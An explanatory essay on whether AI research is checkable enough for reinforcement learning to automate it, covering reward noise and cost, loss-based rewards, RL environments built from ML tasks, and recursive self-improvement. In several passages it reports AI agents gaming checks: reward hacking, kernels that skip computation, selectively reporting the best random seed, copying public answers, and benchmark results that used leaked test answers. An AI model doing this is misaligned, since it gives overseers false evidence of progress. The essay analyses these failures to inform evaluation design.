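# Is AI Research and Development a Verifiable Domain?

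## What makes a task verifiable, and why does it matter for AI research?

CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop from a policy centre at Georgetown University, defines AI research and development (AI R&D) as scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. This work includes writing and running training code, designing experiments, interpreting the results and deciding what to try next. AI systems already do some of it. How much more they can take over depends partly on how companies train them, because reinforcement learning, the method behind many of the largest recent gains, works best where a computer can check success automatically. Many tasks in mathematics and programming can be checked this way, but researchers disagree about whether the same is true of AI R&D. If it is, AI systems might learn to do AI research much as they learned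 to write programs, and so speed up their own development.

### Reinforcement learning and verifiable rewards

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts a task and receives a score (the reward), and the training algorithm then adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For example, a model might be asked to multiply 17 by 24. It writes eight attempts, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. Three end in the correct answer, 408, and five don't. A short program compares each final answer with a stored one and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The average reward is 0.375, so in one common scheme each correct attempt counts as 0.625 above average and each wrong one as 0.375 below. The algorithm then changes the model's internal numbers to make the words of the correct attempts more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable. If the correct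 attempts tend to split 24 into 20 and 4, the model learns to do that more often, even though nobody tells it how to multiply.

When all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, each attempt's score equals the average and the model learns nothing. This kind of RL therefore needs a great many tasks that the model solves only some of the time.

The score in the example is a verifiable reward because an automatic check computes it without human judgment. In a review of 2025 quoted by Willison (2025), Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote that RL from verifiable rewards had become the major new stage in training language models. By practising on puzzles in mathematics and code, the models learned to break problems into intermediate steps without anyone showing them how.

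Mathematics and coding suited the method for practical reasons. There were already huge numbers of exercises with known answers and programs with test suites (collections of small automatic checks on what a program does). Proof checkers could confirm each logical step of a proof. An attempt is only text, so it takes few resources to produce and does no harm if it fails.

### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei generalizes this pattern. Many tasks, such as sudoku, take much longer to solve than to check. Others, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take as much work to check as to solve. Some ideas are harder to check than to propose. Anyone can suggest a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it benefits the general population. Wei puts many scientific hypotheses in this last group, which complicates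 the idea that research is verifiable.

Verifier's law holds that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to verify:

- **Objective truth:** everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- **Speed:** checking a solution takes a few seconds.
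- **Scalability:** a computer can check many solutions at once.
- **Low noise:** the outcome of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
- **Continuous reward:** the check can rank many solutions to one problem, instead of only sorting them into right and wrong.

The list is based on the idea that a network learns most when training can make many adjustments and each carries a lot of information. The law is a rule of thumb, and nobody has measured the proportionality. Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), and that virtually all the popular ones have the first four properties. But Wei also notes that a benchmark without those properties would be unlikely to become popular. The record is therefore good evidence that AI solves checkable tasks quickly, but it includes too few hard-to-check tasks to provide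 much evidence of how much more slowly AI learns those.

People can also make a task more verifiable. Competition problems are trivial to check once someone has written an answer key, and good test coverage saves people from the tedium of reading code for errors. Good checks are useful outside training too. Google's AlphaEvolve, Wei's main example, proposes solutions to a single problem, such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven smaller ones, then scores them and builds on the best. The system doesn't have to carry a skill over to new problems, because the aim is to find one excellent answer. Similarly, someone would need to find a faster training algorithm only once.

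All of these properties come in degrees. For example, a sum has an objective answer, while readers judging an essay can reach a rough consensus at best. Cost can matter even where speed does not, because a check that occupies thousands of chips for a week is expensive even if the researcher can wait. Noise adds to the cost by making repeated runs necessary. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting point give slightly different results, so a small improvement shows up only in an average over several runs, and detecting an improvement half as large takes about four times as many runs.

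Wei's list omits resistance to gaming, though training puts more strain on it than on any of the listed properties. A score can track quality well across ordinary attempts but stop doing so once a model has been trained to maximise it, because training favours whatever raises the score. This is the Goodhart effect. The resulting behaviour, getting a high score without doing what the task was meant to reward, is called reward hacking.

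Even when an AI doesn't game a check, the check may cover only part of what matters. METR (2025), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, gave AI agents 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. The agents often wrote code that did what the task required but that the maintainers could not easily have used as it stood, because it had thin test coverage, poor formatting or low general quality. Models have improved a great deal since those agents of early 2025, but the tests still measure only part of the code's quality.

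In an earlier passage that Willison (2025) quoted, Karpathy gave a shorter set of conditions for an AI to be able to "practice" a task. The environment has to be resettable, so that the AI can start a new attempt; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable by an automatic process. A coding exercise resets in seconds, but a company that has spent a year on one research direction cannot run the year again with a different choice.

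### Checking a result, judging a project, training on the check

People who call AI research verifiable may be making any of three separate claims: that a computer can check the result of an experiment, that someone can check the value of a research project, or that a company can use such checks to train a model.

Suppose a researcher changes how fast a small language model learns at each stage of training, then trains the model with and without the change. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its data, is 3.15 without the change and 3.10 with it. Anyone with the code and data can check this result by repeating the runs.

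The project's value is harder to check, because its purpose was to make a better large model. The gain may disappear in a model a thousand times larger, and a lower loss may not make the model more useful for anything. A different idea might also have been a better use of the month, but nobody can check that directly because the month can't be repeated. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a safety research project in which AI agents far outscored two human researchers on a measure that people had chosen in advance, but the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

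To be useful for training, a check must also be affordable to run thousands of times, on tasks varied enough for the skill to carry over to new ones. An expert's verdict on a finished project may be sound and still be useless as a reward. A laboratory that completed ten large training runs in a year would collect only ten scores, hardly more than the eight that one multiplication problem produced. A check can also be suitable for training without being valuable. If a company trains a model on a fast, cheap score that is badly connected to anything the company cares about, it will get a model that is good at raising that score.

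*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE [software engineering] tasks* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that an easy check helps an AI in two ways. Developers can use the check in training. When the AI later works on a real task, it can also write and run its own tests, see what fails and keep going, so a poor decision along the way rarely ruins the outcome. The essay ranks tasks in three groups: those the AI can easily check for itself, those that only its developers can readily check during training, and those that are hard for anyone to check. The author's impression is that performance drops much more between the first and second groups than between the second and third. If that is right, a training environment that rewards good experiments would give AI research only part of the advantage that programming has. The AI would also need a way to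 tell, while the research is under way, whether it is going well.

### The argument, step by step

According to the open-ended-work objection, gains from RL in checkable domains will not carry over to open-ended work, where nobody sets the goal or standard of success in advance, or where success becomes clear only much later. On this view, transformative AI is further off than those gains suggest.

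The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to press a version of it. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, observed that AI companies were instilling skills one at a time, with purpose-built environments for navigating a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. Either models would soon learn on the job, which would make this effort pointless, or they would not, and then human-level AI was not imminent. Eleven months later Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expected superintelligence by 2030. He had been watching AI's progress in verifiable domains and considering what it implied for AI research. Spelled out, the reasoning runs like this:

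1. RL brings its largest gains in work that an automatic check can score.
2. Most valuable work is open-ended, so these gains alone leave much of it out of reach.
3. AI R&D is checkable enough for training to produce AI systems that match the best human researchers.
4. Large numbers of automated researchers would then find ways to make AI good at open-ended work too, so the lack of checks elsewhere would cause only a short delay.

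The first two steps are the objection. The other two are a way around it through an intelligence explosion, which is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability caused by AI improving AI.

Step 1, that gains are concentrated in checkable work, has decent support. AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, which draws on expert interviews by Britain's AI Security Institute, found expert-level performance in mathematics and coding and weaker performance elsewhere, and attributed the difference to the robust reward signal that an easy check provides. A Redwood Research essay from early 2026 roughly estimated the gap by the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes half the time. Tasks at that threshold were about twenty times as long for easily checked software work that needs few new ideas as for METR's standard set, while the researcher who wrote the essay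 had expected a factor of four. The essay also describes AI "taste" and judgment as improving substantially more slowly than general ability to work as an agent. These are one researcher's estimates and rest partly on private tests.

Claude's recent success on open-ended coding tasks is impressive but only weak evidence against step 1. Anthropic reports that Claude, its model, succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks that staff gave it in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, as judged by another copy of Claude. "Open-ended" there means that the problem arrived without a clear specification. In Anthropic's example, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the fault to one obscure debugging setting. Claude had to find its own method, but the result was easy to check by seeing whether the jobs still crashed.

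Step 2 says that much valuable work lacks even that kind of outcome. AISI's examples are strategic decisions, whose consequences appear slowly and are hard to trace to any one action, and decisions that rest on aesthetic or intuitive judgment. Conceptual advances in science can be even harder to verify. Patel and the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson discussed cases in which confirming a breakthrough could take a century.

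Step 4 can fail even if AI research turns out to be fully checkable. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, separate the "narrow" abilities that improve algorithms from the "broad" ones that the wider economy uses. Narrow abilities could keep improving themselves for some time while broad ones lagged, for instance because data for the broad ones was scarce, though they allow that narrow progress may eventually spill over. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* gives a reason to expect a quick spillover. AI companies are always trying to automate their own research, so the easy gains there are already gone, whereas less lucrative kinds of work have received little such effort and could be automated quickly once they do. Patel's own position depends on Step 4, because Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive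 self-improvement*, still maintains that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this holds them back in ordinary jobs.

That leaves step 3, the claim that AI R&D is itself a verifiable domain. The whole argument depends on this step, and evidence about research can test it more directly than the others. The claim may be true of only some parts of the field. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where verification takes few resources, as in making trained models run more efficiently, and less where it takes many, as in designing new architectures (the basic layout of a network). If progress is confined to the parts that are easier to verify, it could surge and then stall because the other parts hold it back.

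Anthropic doubts that the hard-to-check part matters so much. It says most progress is incremental and comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Anthropic also argues that even if Claude never acquires research taste (skill at choosing problems, experiments and interpretations before their results are known), researchers who focused on direction and left the rest to AI would each steer far more work, and progress would still compound. That is plausible, but it supports a weaker conclusion than step 3, because human judgment would still limit the pace. How much it would do so depends on how much of the progress comes from choosing well.

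### Rival meanings of recursive self-improvement

AI improving AI is usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI). The term's core meaning is AI systems building more capable successors, but usage differs beyond that. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) begins its survey with the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines and so set off an intelligence explosion. The phrase spread only later, through Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings in the 2000s.

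Two METR researchers, Whitfill and Cunningham, sort current uses of the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) by how strong the feedback has to be. For Karpathy, Patel and Elon Musk, any feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models counts as RSI. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert reserves the term for feedback strong enough to make growth super-exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote *When AI builds itself* for Anthropic, require an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. Elsewhere, Clark contrasts this "maximalist" version with a "prosaic" one in which AI laboratories merely become more productive at a compounding rate.

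There are also looser uses. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and finds that they use terms such as "self-refine", "self-play" and "self-evolve" for very different ambitions. These terms can describe both a model that revises its own draft answer and a system that conducts AI research, though revising an answer may leave the model itself unchanged.

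Instead of using RSI as a technical term, Cunningham and colleagues define "self-sustaining acceleration" as the point at which AI systems suffice to accelerate progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. They keep "intelligence explosion" for the extreme case in which capabilities become infinite in finite time. This is mathematically possible if each doubling of capability takes half as long as the last. If the first takes twelve months, the second six and the third three, infinitely many doublings fit into 24 months. No real process would complete such a series, and most authors use the term for any very rapid rise that feeds itself. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines a rise driven by better software alone, on a fixed stock of computer hardware.

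Automating AI research is different from accelerating it. AI could replace every human researcher and progress could still slow down, if each improvement were harder to find than the last. Progress could also accelerate while people still chose the direction of research. So how much checkable work recursive self-improvement (RSI) requires depends on how RSI is defined. In the loosest sense, it means only that AI contributes to AI development, which requires some checkable engineering and is already happening. An AI that built its successor with full autonomy would also have to choose what to research, and that is the task for which it is hardest to find a reward that can be computed in seconds.

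## Which parts of AI research give a signal that can be checked?

Some tasks in building a leading AI model give much quicker and clearer feedback than others. CSET sorts the tasks by who usually does them. Research engineers write the code for experiments, keep runs from crashing, fix bugs and look for ways to save computing power. Research scientists propose hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas should get the available chips. Most of the tasks that can be checked quickly are engineering tasks.

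For *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) spoke to eight researchers on behalf of Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. They described their work as a loop of hypothesis, experiment and results. Planning seemed to take them little time, while coding and debugging took a lot, even for senior researchers. Agents now do much of the coding and debugging. AISI's *Technical primer*, from November 2026, describes agents that write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. It may take a year to evaluate those decisions, even when they are made in an afternoon.

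The table compares seven kinds of work. The delays and costs are order-of-magnitude estimates, not published measurements. "Small" means a model that trains in minutes on one machine, and "large" means one near the size of the best models.

| Work | Signal | Delay | Cost of one reading | Noise | How easily gamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster training code | Running time, plus a check that the outputs still match | Seconds to minutes | Cents to a few dollars | Low | Easily, if the output check is weak |
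| Architecture and optimiser changes | Loss, or the time taken to reach a fixed loss | Minutes (small) to months (large) | A few dollars to many millions | Often larger than the gain | Moderately, through lucky runs and weak baselines |
| Data selection | Loss and benchmark scores of a model trained on the data | Hours to weeks | Tens of dollars to millions | Moderate to high | Easily, with data that resembles the test |
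| Post-training | Benchmark scores and people's ratings | Hours to weeks | Tens of dollars to millions | High | Easily |
| Designing evaluations | Whether scores predict performance in real use | Weeks to months | Mostly expert time | High | Easily, if difficulty alone earns credit |
| Interpreting results | Whether a follow-up experiment comes out as predicted | Hours to weeks | One or more further experiments | High | Moderately, by choosing easy predictions |
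| Choosing directions | Whether the research pays off | Months to years | A large share of a research budget | Very high, with no control group | Has no direct score, and stand-ins are easy to game |

### Faster code

The clearest case is kernel design. A kernel is a piece of low-level code that carries out an operation, such as matrix multiplication, on a particular chip. Better kernels let a company train and run models with less hardware. Clark notes in *Automating AI Research* that kernel design is unusually well suited to AI because its rewards are easy to verify. A checking program runs the old and new kernels on the same inputs, compares the outputs and times both.

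Checking a new kernel's output against a reference matters as much as timing it, because a kernel that skipped the computation would run fastest. The check has to allow small differences, since two correct kernels can round numbers differently, but an AI could exploit that allowance by computing less precisely than the model needs. Fresh random inputs, strict tolerances and a short training run with the new kernel catch most such tricks and require little compute.

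In other engineering work, the fact that a program runs to the end is only weak evidence that it is correct. One of Owen's interviewees said that the hard bugs are those where no code throws an error but the results are wrong. Training code is prone to such bugs because a model can often learn despite a mistake, though somewhat less well than it should.

Monitoring a training run gives both clear and unclear signals. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists catching and fixing problems in a run among the more than sixty tasks it identifies in the work of a leading laboratory. A crash is obvious at once, but a sudden rise in the loss may disappear by itself or ruin the run, and it can take hours of further training to find out which.

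A good check also doesn't guarantee that AI can do the task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). Inference code is among the easiest things in AI R&D to test for speed and correctness, so the agents probably failed more because the tasks were hard than because they lacked feedback.

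### The loss curve as a reward

Researchers usually judge a new architecture or optimiser by the loss. An optimiser is the rule that uses a model's errors to adjust its internal numbers. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, shows how well judging by the loss can work. Competitors race to train a small language model, with 124 million adjustable numbers, to a loss of 3.28 on eight H100s, which are Nvidia data-centre chips. The loss is measured on validation text, which the model doesn't see in training.

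*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that training to this level took 45 minutes in early 2024 and about 3 minutes by January 2025. In May 2026 djdumpling announced a record of 81.2 seconds (*modded nanoGPT WR*, 2026), about 33 times as fast as at the start, though the rules have changed since then. Some single changes had large effects. In *modded nanogpt remixed*, replacing the common optimiser Adam with a newer one, Muon, cut the time for a tuned model from 10 minutes 15 seconds to 6 minutes 7 seconds. For a model this small, switching to Muon sped up training about as much as having 1.7 times the hardware would. CSET lists this kind of measure, the computing power needed to reach a fixed loss, as one indicator of overall progress in AI R&D.

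The loss has two advantages as a reward: it is computed automatically, and it is continuous. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability *p* to the piece that actually comes next, and the loss is the average of −ln *p*. A loss of 3.28 means a typical probability of about 1 in 27. Eight failed research ideas would almost never have exactly the same loss, so a training algorithm could learn from which of them failed least, whereas eight wrong answers to a multiplication problem would all score zero.

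The loss can also be measured throughout a run, so a researcher can stop an unpromising run early. This takes some care because loss curves can cross. For example, reducing the learning rate early in training often makes the loss drop at once, but a run that keeps the rate high for longer may finish with a lower loss.

The loss doesn't measure usefulness. An improvement of 0.005 means that the model gives the right continuation about half a percent more probability on average. The same gain could come from better arithmetic or from better guesses at the standard phrases in cookie notices. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, an essay from Nathan Lambert's newsletter, argued in 2025 that lowering the loss and processing more text are verifiable goals but were no longer what limited progress. It added that such narrow signals would not lead anyone to attempt GPT-3 or to scale up RL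 as OpenAI did for its reasoning model o1. GPT-3 is a weak example, because OpenAI had found that loss falls predictably as models grow, and this was part of the case for building it. The example of o1 is stronger, because its training aimed at correct answers rather than better prediction of ordinary text.

People can also lower the loss without improving the model, most simply by making the text easier to predict. The speedrun's rules, set out in *modded nanogpt*, therefore forbid changes to the training and validation data. Runs also have to be timed in the same way. When the organisers changed how they timed runs in early 2025, the existing record went from 2.933 to 2.997 minutes. That difference of almost four seconds is larger than the 0.6 seconds by which the record of May 2026 improved on the previous one.

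### What one reliable comparison costs

Random variation between training runs can make a reward unreliable. For example, if the loss varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, and a new idea lowers the true average loss by 0.005, comparing one run with the idea to one without it would rank them correctly only about 64% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss.

A researcher who wants to be surer can repeat both versions and compare the averages. The standard formula for the number of runs per arm, meaning runs of each version, is:

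**n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²**

The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, so an idea with no effect would seem to make a difference only one time in twenty. The 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%, so the experiment would detect a real improvement of this size four times in five. With the numbers above, n = 2 × 7.84 × 4 = 62.7, which rounds up to 63 runs per arm, or 126 in all.

These numbers are close to those of a real contest. *record submissions*, a guide to a small-model competition run by OpenAI, requires a new entry to beat the best one by 0.005 nats, the unit of loss used here, at a significance level of 1%. At that stricter level, the illustrative case would need 94 runs per arm instead of 63. The contest also limits training to ten minutes on eight H100s, a realistic length for a small run.

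At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, one such run costs $3.33 and the 126 runs cost $420. They would occupy one machine for 21 hours, or 126 machines for ten minutes. If a run near the size of a leading model cost $10 million, also an illustrative figure, the same comparison would cost $1.26 billion.

The price would be lower if a laboratory had run its existing version so often that it knew the average almost exactly. The 2 in the formula would then disappear, and the new idea would need only 32 runs, or about $107 at small scale. Large models may also vary less between runs. If σ were 0.002, the formula would give three runs per arm, but the large comparison would still cost $60 million for one reward.

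RL also doesn't need every reward to be reliable. Random errors partly cancel over many attempts, so it may be better to test many ideas once than to test one idea 63 times. But even a modest round of training, with eight attempts at each of 1,000 tasks, needs 8,000 rewards. Checking 8,000 multiplications costs almost nothing, but 8,000 small runs, one per reward, would cost about $27,000 in total. Using 32 runs per reward would cost about $850,000. Neither figure includes the cost of the AI that does the research. If each run cost $10 million, even one run per reward would cost $80 billion.

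A laboratory can therefore use loss as a training reward only in small models, and has to hope that what works in them also works in large ones.

Noise also makes it possible to cheat. An agent that reran unchanged code 20 times and reported only the best result would, on average, show an apparent gain of about 0.019 in the illustrative case, nearly four times the real improvement. The AI company Prime Intellect has let autonomous agents compete in a version of the speedrun where they can change only the optimiser and related settings, and must reach the target loss in as few training steps as possible. Results have to clear a statistical threshold to prevent what the company calls "seed hacking" (the seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices). Counting steps avoids the trouble with timing, but it would also favour an optimiser that took fewer but much slower steps.

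Architecture research gets harder to verify as the field matures, because the remaining improvements are smaller and the number of runs needed to detect one grows with the inverse square of its size. In the illustrative case, detecting an improvement of 0.0025 instead of 0.005 would take 252 runs per arm. djdumpling and two classmates at Yale went through dozens of failed experiments before they gained 0.7%. They added a small adjustable gate to part of the network, which let them cut 30 training steps and still reach the target.

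### Data, post-training and evaluations

To select training data, researchers can train the same model on two collections of text and compare the losses, but the choice of validation text can decide which collection wins. A model trained on many encyclopaedia articles will do well on encyclopaedia articles and perhaps badly on computer code. Researchers therefore also look at benchmark scores, which are closer to what they care about but are also noisy. If a model answers 60% of 500 questions correctly, chance in the selection of questions alone gives the score a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. Comparing two models on the same questions removes some of that noise, but a gain of one point may still be due to chance. Mistakes in the answer key also limit how accurate the scores can be, and repeating the test doesn't correct them. Clark mentions that about 6% of the labels in the validation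 set of ImageNet, a standard collection of images, are wrong or ambiguous.

Post-training turns a predictor of text into a useful assistant. PostTrainBench, a benchmark that Clark describes, makes part of this work a checkable task. An AI agent receives a small model and tries to raise the model's score on a benchmark, such as one in mathematics, coding or health. The benchmark compares the result with versions that companies' own researchers trained from the same models, which is a demanding standard. Scoring is automatic, and using a small model keeps the cost low.

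In practice, a company's post-training has many goals at once, and improving one can damage another. Interconnects describes training many versions of a model and sometimes merging them to add new abilities gradually. It cites a 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o sycophantic as an example of this going wrong. Improvements can also be unexpected. While developing the open model Tülu 3, Lambert's team found that a small set of artificial examples of following instructions also improved mathematics and reasoning. The essay calls this "a lucky find" and says that no one could have reached it through incremental optimization. This is only partly an argument against verifiability, because a broad set of benchmarks could confirm the gain once someone had tried the data, even though nothing indicated beforehand that the data was worth trying.

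Benchmark scores are also easy to raise without an equal gain in skill. According to Interconnects, laboratories don't train on the test questions themselves, but they commonly pay for new training data that looks practically identical. The score doesn't show how much of the resulting gain is real skill and how much is familiarity with one style of question.

The design of evaluations is important because so much other work relies on them for its signal, but there is no quick way to check whether an evaluation is good. A good one should predict how well models do in real use, and collecting that evidence takes weeks or months. Researchers can easily confirm that current models score poorly on a test, but rewarding difficulty would also favour ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys.

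### Interpretation and direction

Interpretations of results can be checked indirectly, through further experiments. Suppose a researcher believes that a new architecture does better than an old one because it handles long documents well. If so, its advantage should shrink when both are trained only on short documents. But each explanation the researcher wants to rule out requires another experiment, which is as noisy as the first.

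Failures are especially hard to interpret. One of Owen's interviewees imagined asking an agent to implement a method from a paper and being told that it failed. A low score could mean that the method doesn't work or that the agent made a mistake. Successes can mislead too, since almost any idea looks promising when compared with a poorly tuned baseline. Repeating the experiments carefully can settle these doubts, but it makes the reward slower and more expensive to obtain.

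Choosing what to work on has the weakest signal. CSET divides AI R&D into levels, from engineering up through conducting experiments and proposing ideas to strategy and leadership. In January 2026 it knew of no benchmarks for proposing ideas or for strategy and leadership. It suggested testing ideas by measuring how far an AI could improve another model on something like training loss. This is feasible but doesn't test whether loss was the right thing to improve. For strategy, it suggested judging entire research campaigns. A realistic test would need a company's code, data and records of past experiments, which companies keep private.

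OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale systems up. So people still make the decisions that get the least feedback. This alone doesn't show that AI would make them badly, since a company may have other reasons to leave them to people.

Epoch AI warns against "streetlighting", or extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure. In its own list, it tries to divide decisions that need taste into smaller ones, such as whether to scale up a particular post-training recipe. A laboratory can check that decision within weeks, but only if it scales the recipe up. If it rejects the recipe, nobody trains the large model that would have shown whether the rejection was a mistake. The same is true of whole research programmes, except that the results take years. If the payoff from a research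 direction were as noisy, relative to its true advantage, as the loss in the illustrative case, a fair comparison would need 63 laboratories pursuing it and 63 pursuing the alternative.

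## How are machine-learning tasks turned into training environments?

An RL environment combines a task, the files and tools needed to work on it, and a procedure for scoring the result, so that an agent can practise the task many times. To build one from machine-learning work, a designer picks a problem whose outcome a program can measure, such as improving a classifier's accuracy or reducing a small model's loss. The designer also sets the goal, the data and the metric, and the agent has to find a method that scores well. The agent therefore gets no practice in deciding which problems are worth solving.

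### The parts of an environment

*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the environment from the task. The environment, in this narrow sense, is what the agent can do and how its surroundings respond. The task adds a reward, a starting point and a time limit. For example, an agent can practise finding the exit or patrolling the corridors in the same maze. In machine-learning research, the surroundings are a computer with a graphics processor (GPU), on which the agent types commands, edits files and runs programs. Thousands of tasks can share this setup, so most of the work of adding a task is preparing its data, code and scoring.

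Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026), in *ML-AutoResearch*, write such a task as **T = (q, d, C, V)**. One of their examples uses HotpotQA, a public set of questions that require combining facts from several documents. The agent has to build a system that reads ten paragraphs, answers a question about them and identifies the sentences that support the answer. The four parts are:

- *q*, the specification, which states the goal, the metric and the format of a submission. Here a submission is a file with an answer and a list of supporting sentences for every question.
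- *d*, the dataset, which is HotpotQA with a description and some example rows.
- *C*, the starter code, including a baseline that runs but does badly. This one learns nothing. It answers "yes" if a question begins with a word like "is" or "did", and otherwise gives the title of the first paragraph.
- *V*, the evaluation procedure, a program that turns any submission into one number. It measures how well the answer overlaps with the correct one, does the same for the supporting sentences, multiplies the two results and averages over all questions.

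The baseline scores 0.022 out of a possible 1.

### One attempt from start to finish

An attempt, or episode, begins when the software copies the task's files into a fresh workspace and shows the agent the specification. In each round that follows, the agent sees the output of its last command, writes its reasoning and issues the next command.

In the HotpotQA task, a sensible agent would read the baseline and the scorer, run both and see that the baseline scores 0.022. It might then write a script that trains a small language model to pick out relevant sentences. If the script runs out of memory, the agent can reduce the amount of text processed at once and start again. It can then have the scorer evaluate its submission. If the score is 0.31, for example, the agent can look at the questions the model got wrong, change the model and submit again. The episode ends when the agent stops or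 reaches the maximum number of rounds, *H*.

The final score is that of the best submission, max *V*(*a*) over all submissions *a*. In RL, this would be the reward for the whole episode. It would not show which of perhaps a hundred commands had helped, so the training algorithm would have to estimate that from many attempts.

### Generating tasks automatically

Writing tasks by hand is slow, so Cai and colleagues had GPT-5 write them. GPT-5 first lists research topics, then proposes a task and a dataset for each. The pipeline searches for a matching dataset on Hugging Face, a website that hosts public datasets and models, and drops the topic if it finds none. GPT-5 then writes the specification, baseline and scorer for each remaining task.

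GPT-5 tests each new task by attempting it. If the attempt crashes or produces no usable score, the pipeline randomly has GPT-5 either repair the code using the error log or rewrite it from scratch. Repair alone tended to get stuck on a flawed design, while restarting every time threw away useful work. After a set number of failures, the pipeline discards the task.

Of 1,000 topics, 914 had a suitable dataset and 555 became working tasks. GPT-5 then tried each task up to 256 times. It beat the baseline consistently on 175 tasks and sometimes on another 185. On 123 it produced valid results that never beat the baseline, and on 72 it produced nothing valid. If the reward were 1 for beating the baseline and 0 otherwise, nearly all of GPT-5's attempts would score alike on 370 of the 555 tasks, so GPT-5 would learn little from them. A continuous score would make many of those tasks useful.

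The test shows that a task runs, but not that its score measures the right thing. In the HotpotQA task, the scorer takes the correct answers from a public part of the dataset. Under the specification, the agent also uses this part to choose between models. An agent could copy the answers into its submission and score a perfect 1. GPT-5 was also instructed to keep every task under 30 minutes, but this one allows five hours of training.

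### Training by imitation

Cai and colleagues used these environments for imitation rather than RL. They collected about 34,000 of GPT-5's attempts, kept about 17,000 good ones, and trained smaller open models from the Qwen3 family to reproduce GPT-5's reasoning and commands. They used the score only to help choose which attempts to keep. They describe RL on the same tasks as the natural next step.

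Imitating GPT-5 improved the models' results on MLGym, a collection of 13 research tasks. A measure called AUP (area under the performance profile) combines the results. It takes the share of tasks on which an agent comes within a given factor of the best agent's result, and adds up these shares over a range of factors. AUP rose by 5.7% for the model with 4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), 9.1% for the 8-billion model and 5.9% for the 14-billion model. Imitating a weaker open model instead still raised AUP by about 3%. On MLAgentBench, an older collection, the largest model's average score improved from 0.13 to 0.42 after imitating GPT-5.

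Much of the gain came from the models finishing more of their experiments. On three MLGym tasks involving games and control problems, the smallest model never produced a valid result before training but did so in every run afterwards. The untrained models had mostly got stuck in loops of useless code edits.

Some of the other gains are suspicious. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the trained 8- and 14-billion-parameter models both averaged 66.7% accuracy over three runs, with one invalid run counted as zero. Each model's two valid runs must therefore have scored essentially 100%, which even the best published classifiers don't reach. The 14-billion-parameter model's average on an image-captioning task is also consistent with two perfect scores and one ordinary one, but a perfect score there requires reproducing people's captions word for word. The models most likely had access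 to the test answers. If so, part of the improvement in AUP doesn't reflect better research skill.

### From MLE-bench to ResearchGym

Researchers built most of the well-known collections to measure agents, but the same packages can be used for training.

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024) turns 75 competitions from Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, into tasks that an agent can attempt offline. The agent gets a description and a dataset and submits a file of predictions. A program scores the file with the competition's metric and awards the medal that a human entrant with the same score would have won. In competitions with at least 1,000 teams, a bronze medal requires a place in the top 10%. The main result is the share of attempts that win any medal.

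On OpenAI's *MLE-bench*, the best agent in 2024 won a medal in 16.9% of competitions. In April 2026 the top score on the leaderboard was 77.8%, but the agent's developers had acknowledged that it used leaked test answers. The best score not flagged for this was 61.3%. *Pro² Agent* (November 2026) reports 76.0%, or 57 medals, in a single run with 48 hours per competition, twice the usual limit.

METR's RE-Bench, also from 2024, consists of seven harder engineering problems, which human experts attempted under the same time limits as the agents. *MLGym* (Nathani, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) summarises the result: with two hours each, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts, but with eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 they scored twice as high as the agents. These results are for 2024 agents, but they show how much a comparison with people can depend on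 the time limit.

MLGym was the first of these collections designed with RL in mind. Its tasks range from image classification to game strategies and a logic puzzle, and each comes with a baseline to improve. Nathani and colleagues rank improving a baseline second-lowest on a six-level scale that runs from reproducing papers to pursuing a research agenda for years. The models they tested usually beat the baselines by finding better settings, without inventing new algorithms. MLGym has no simple current record because an agent's AUP score depends on which other agents it is compared with.

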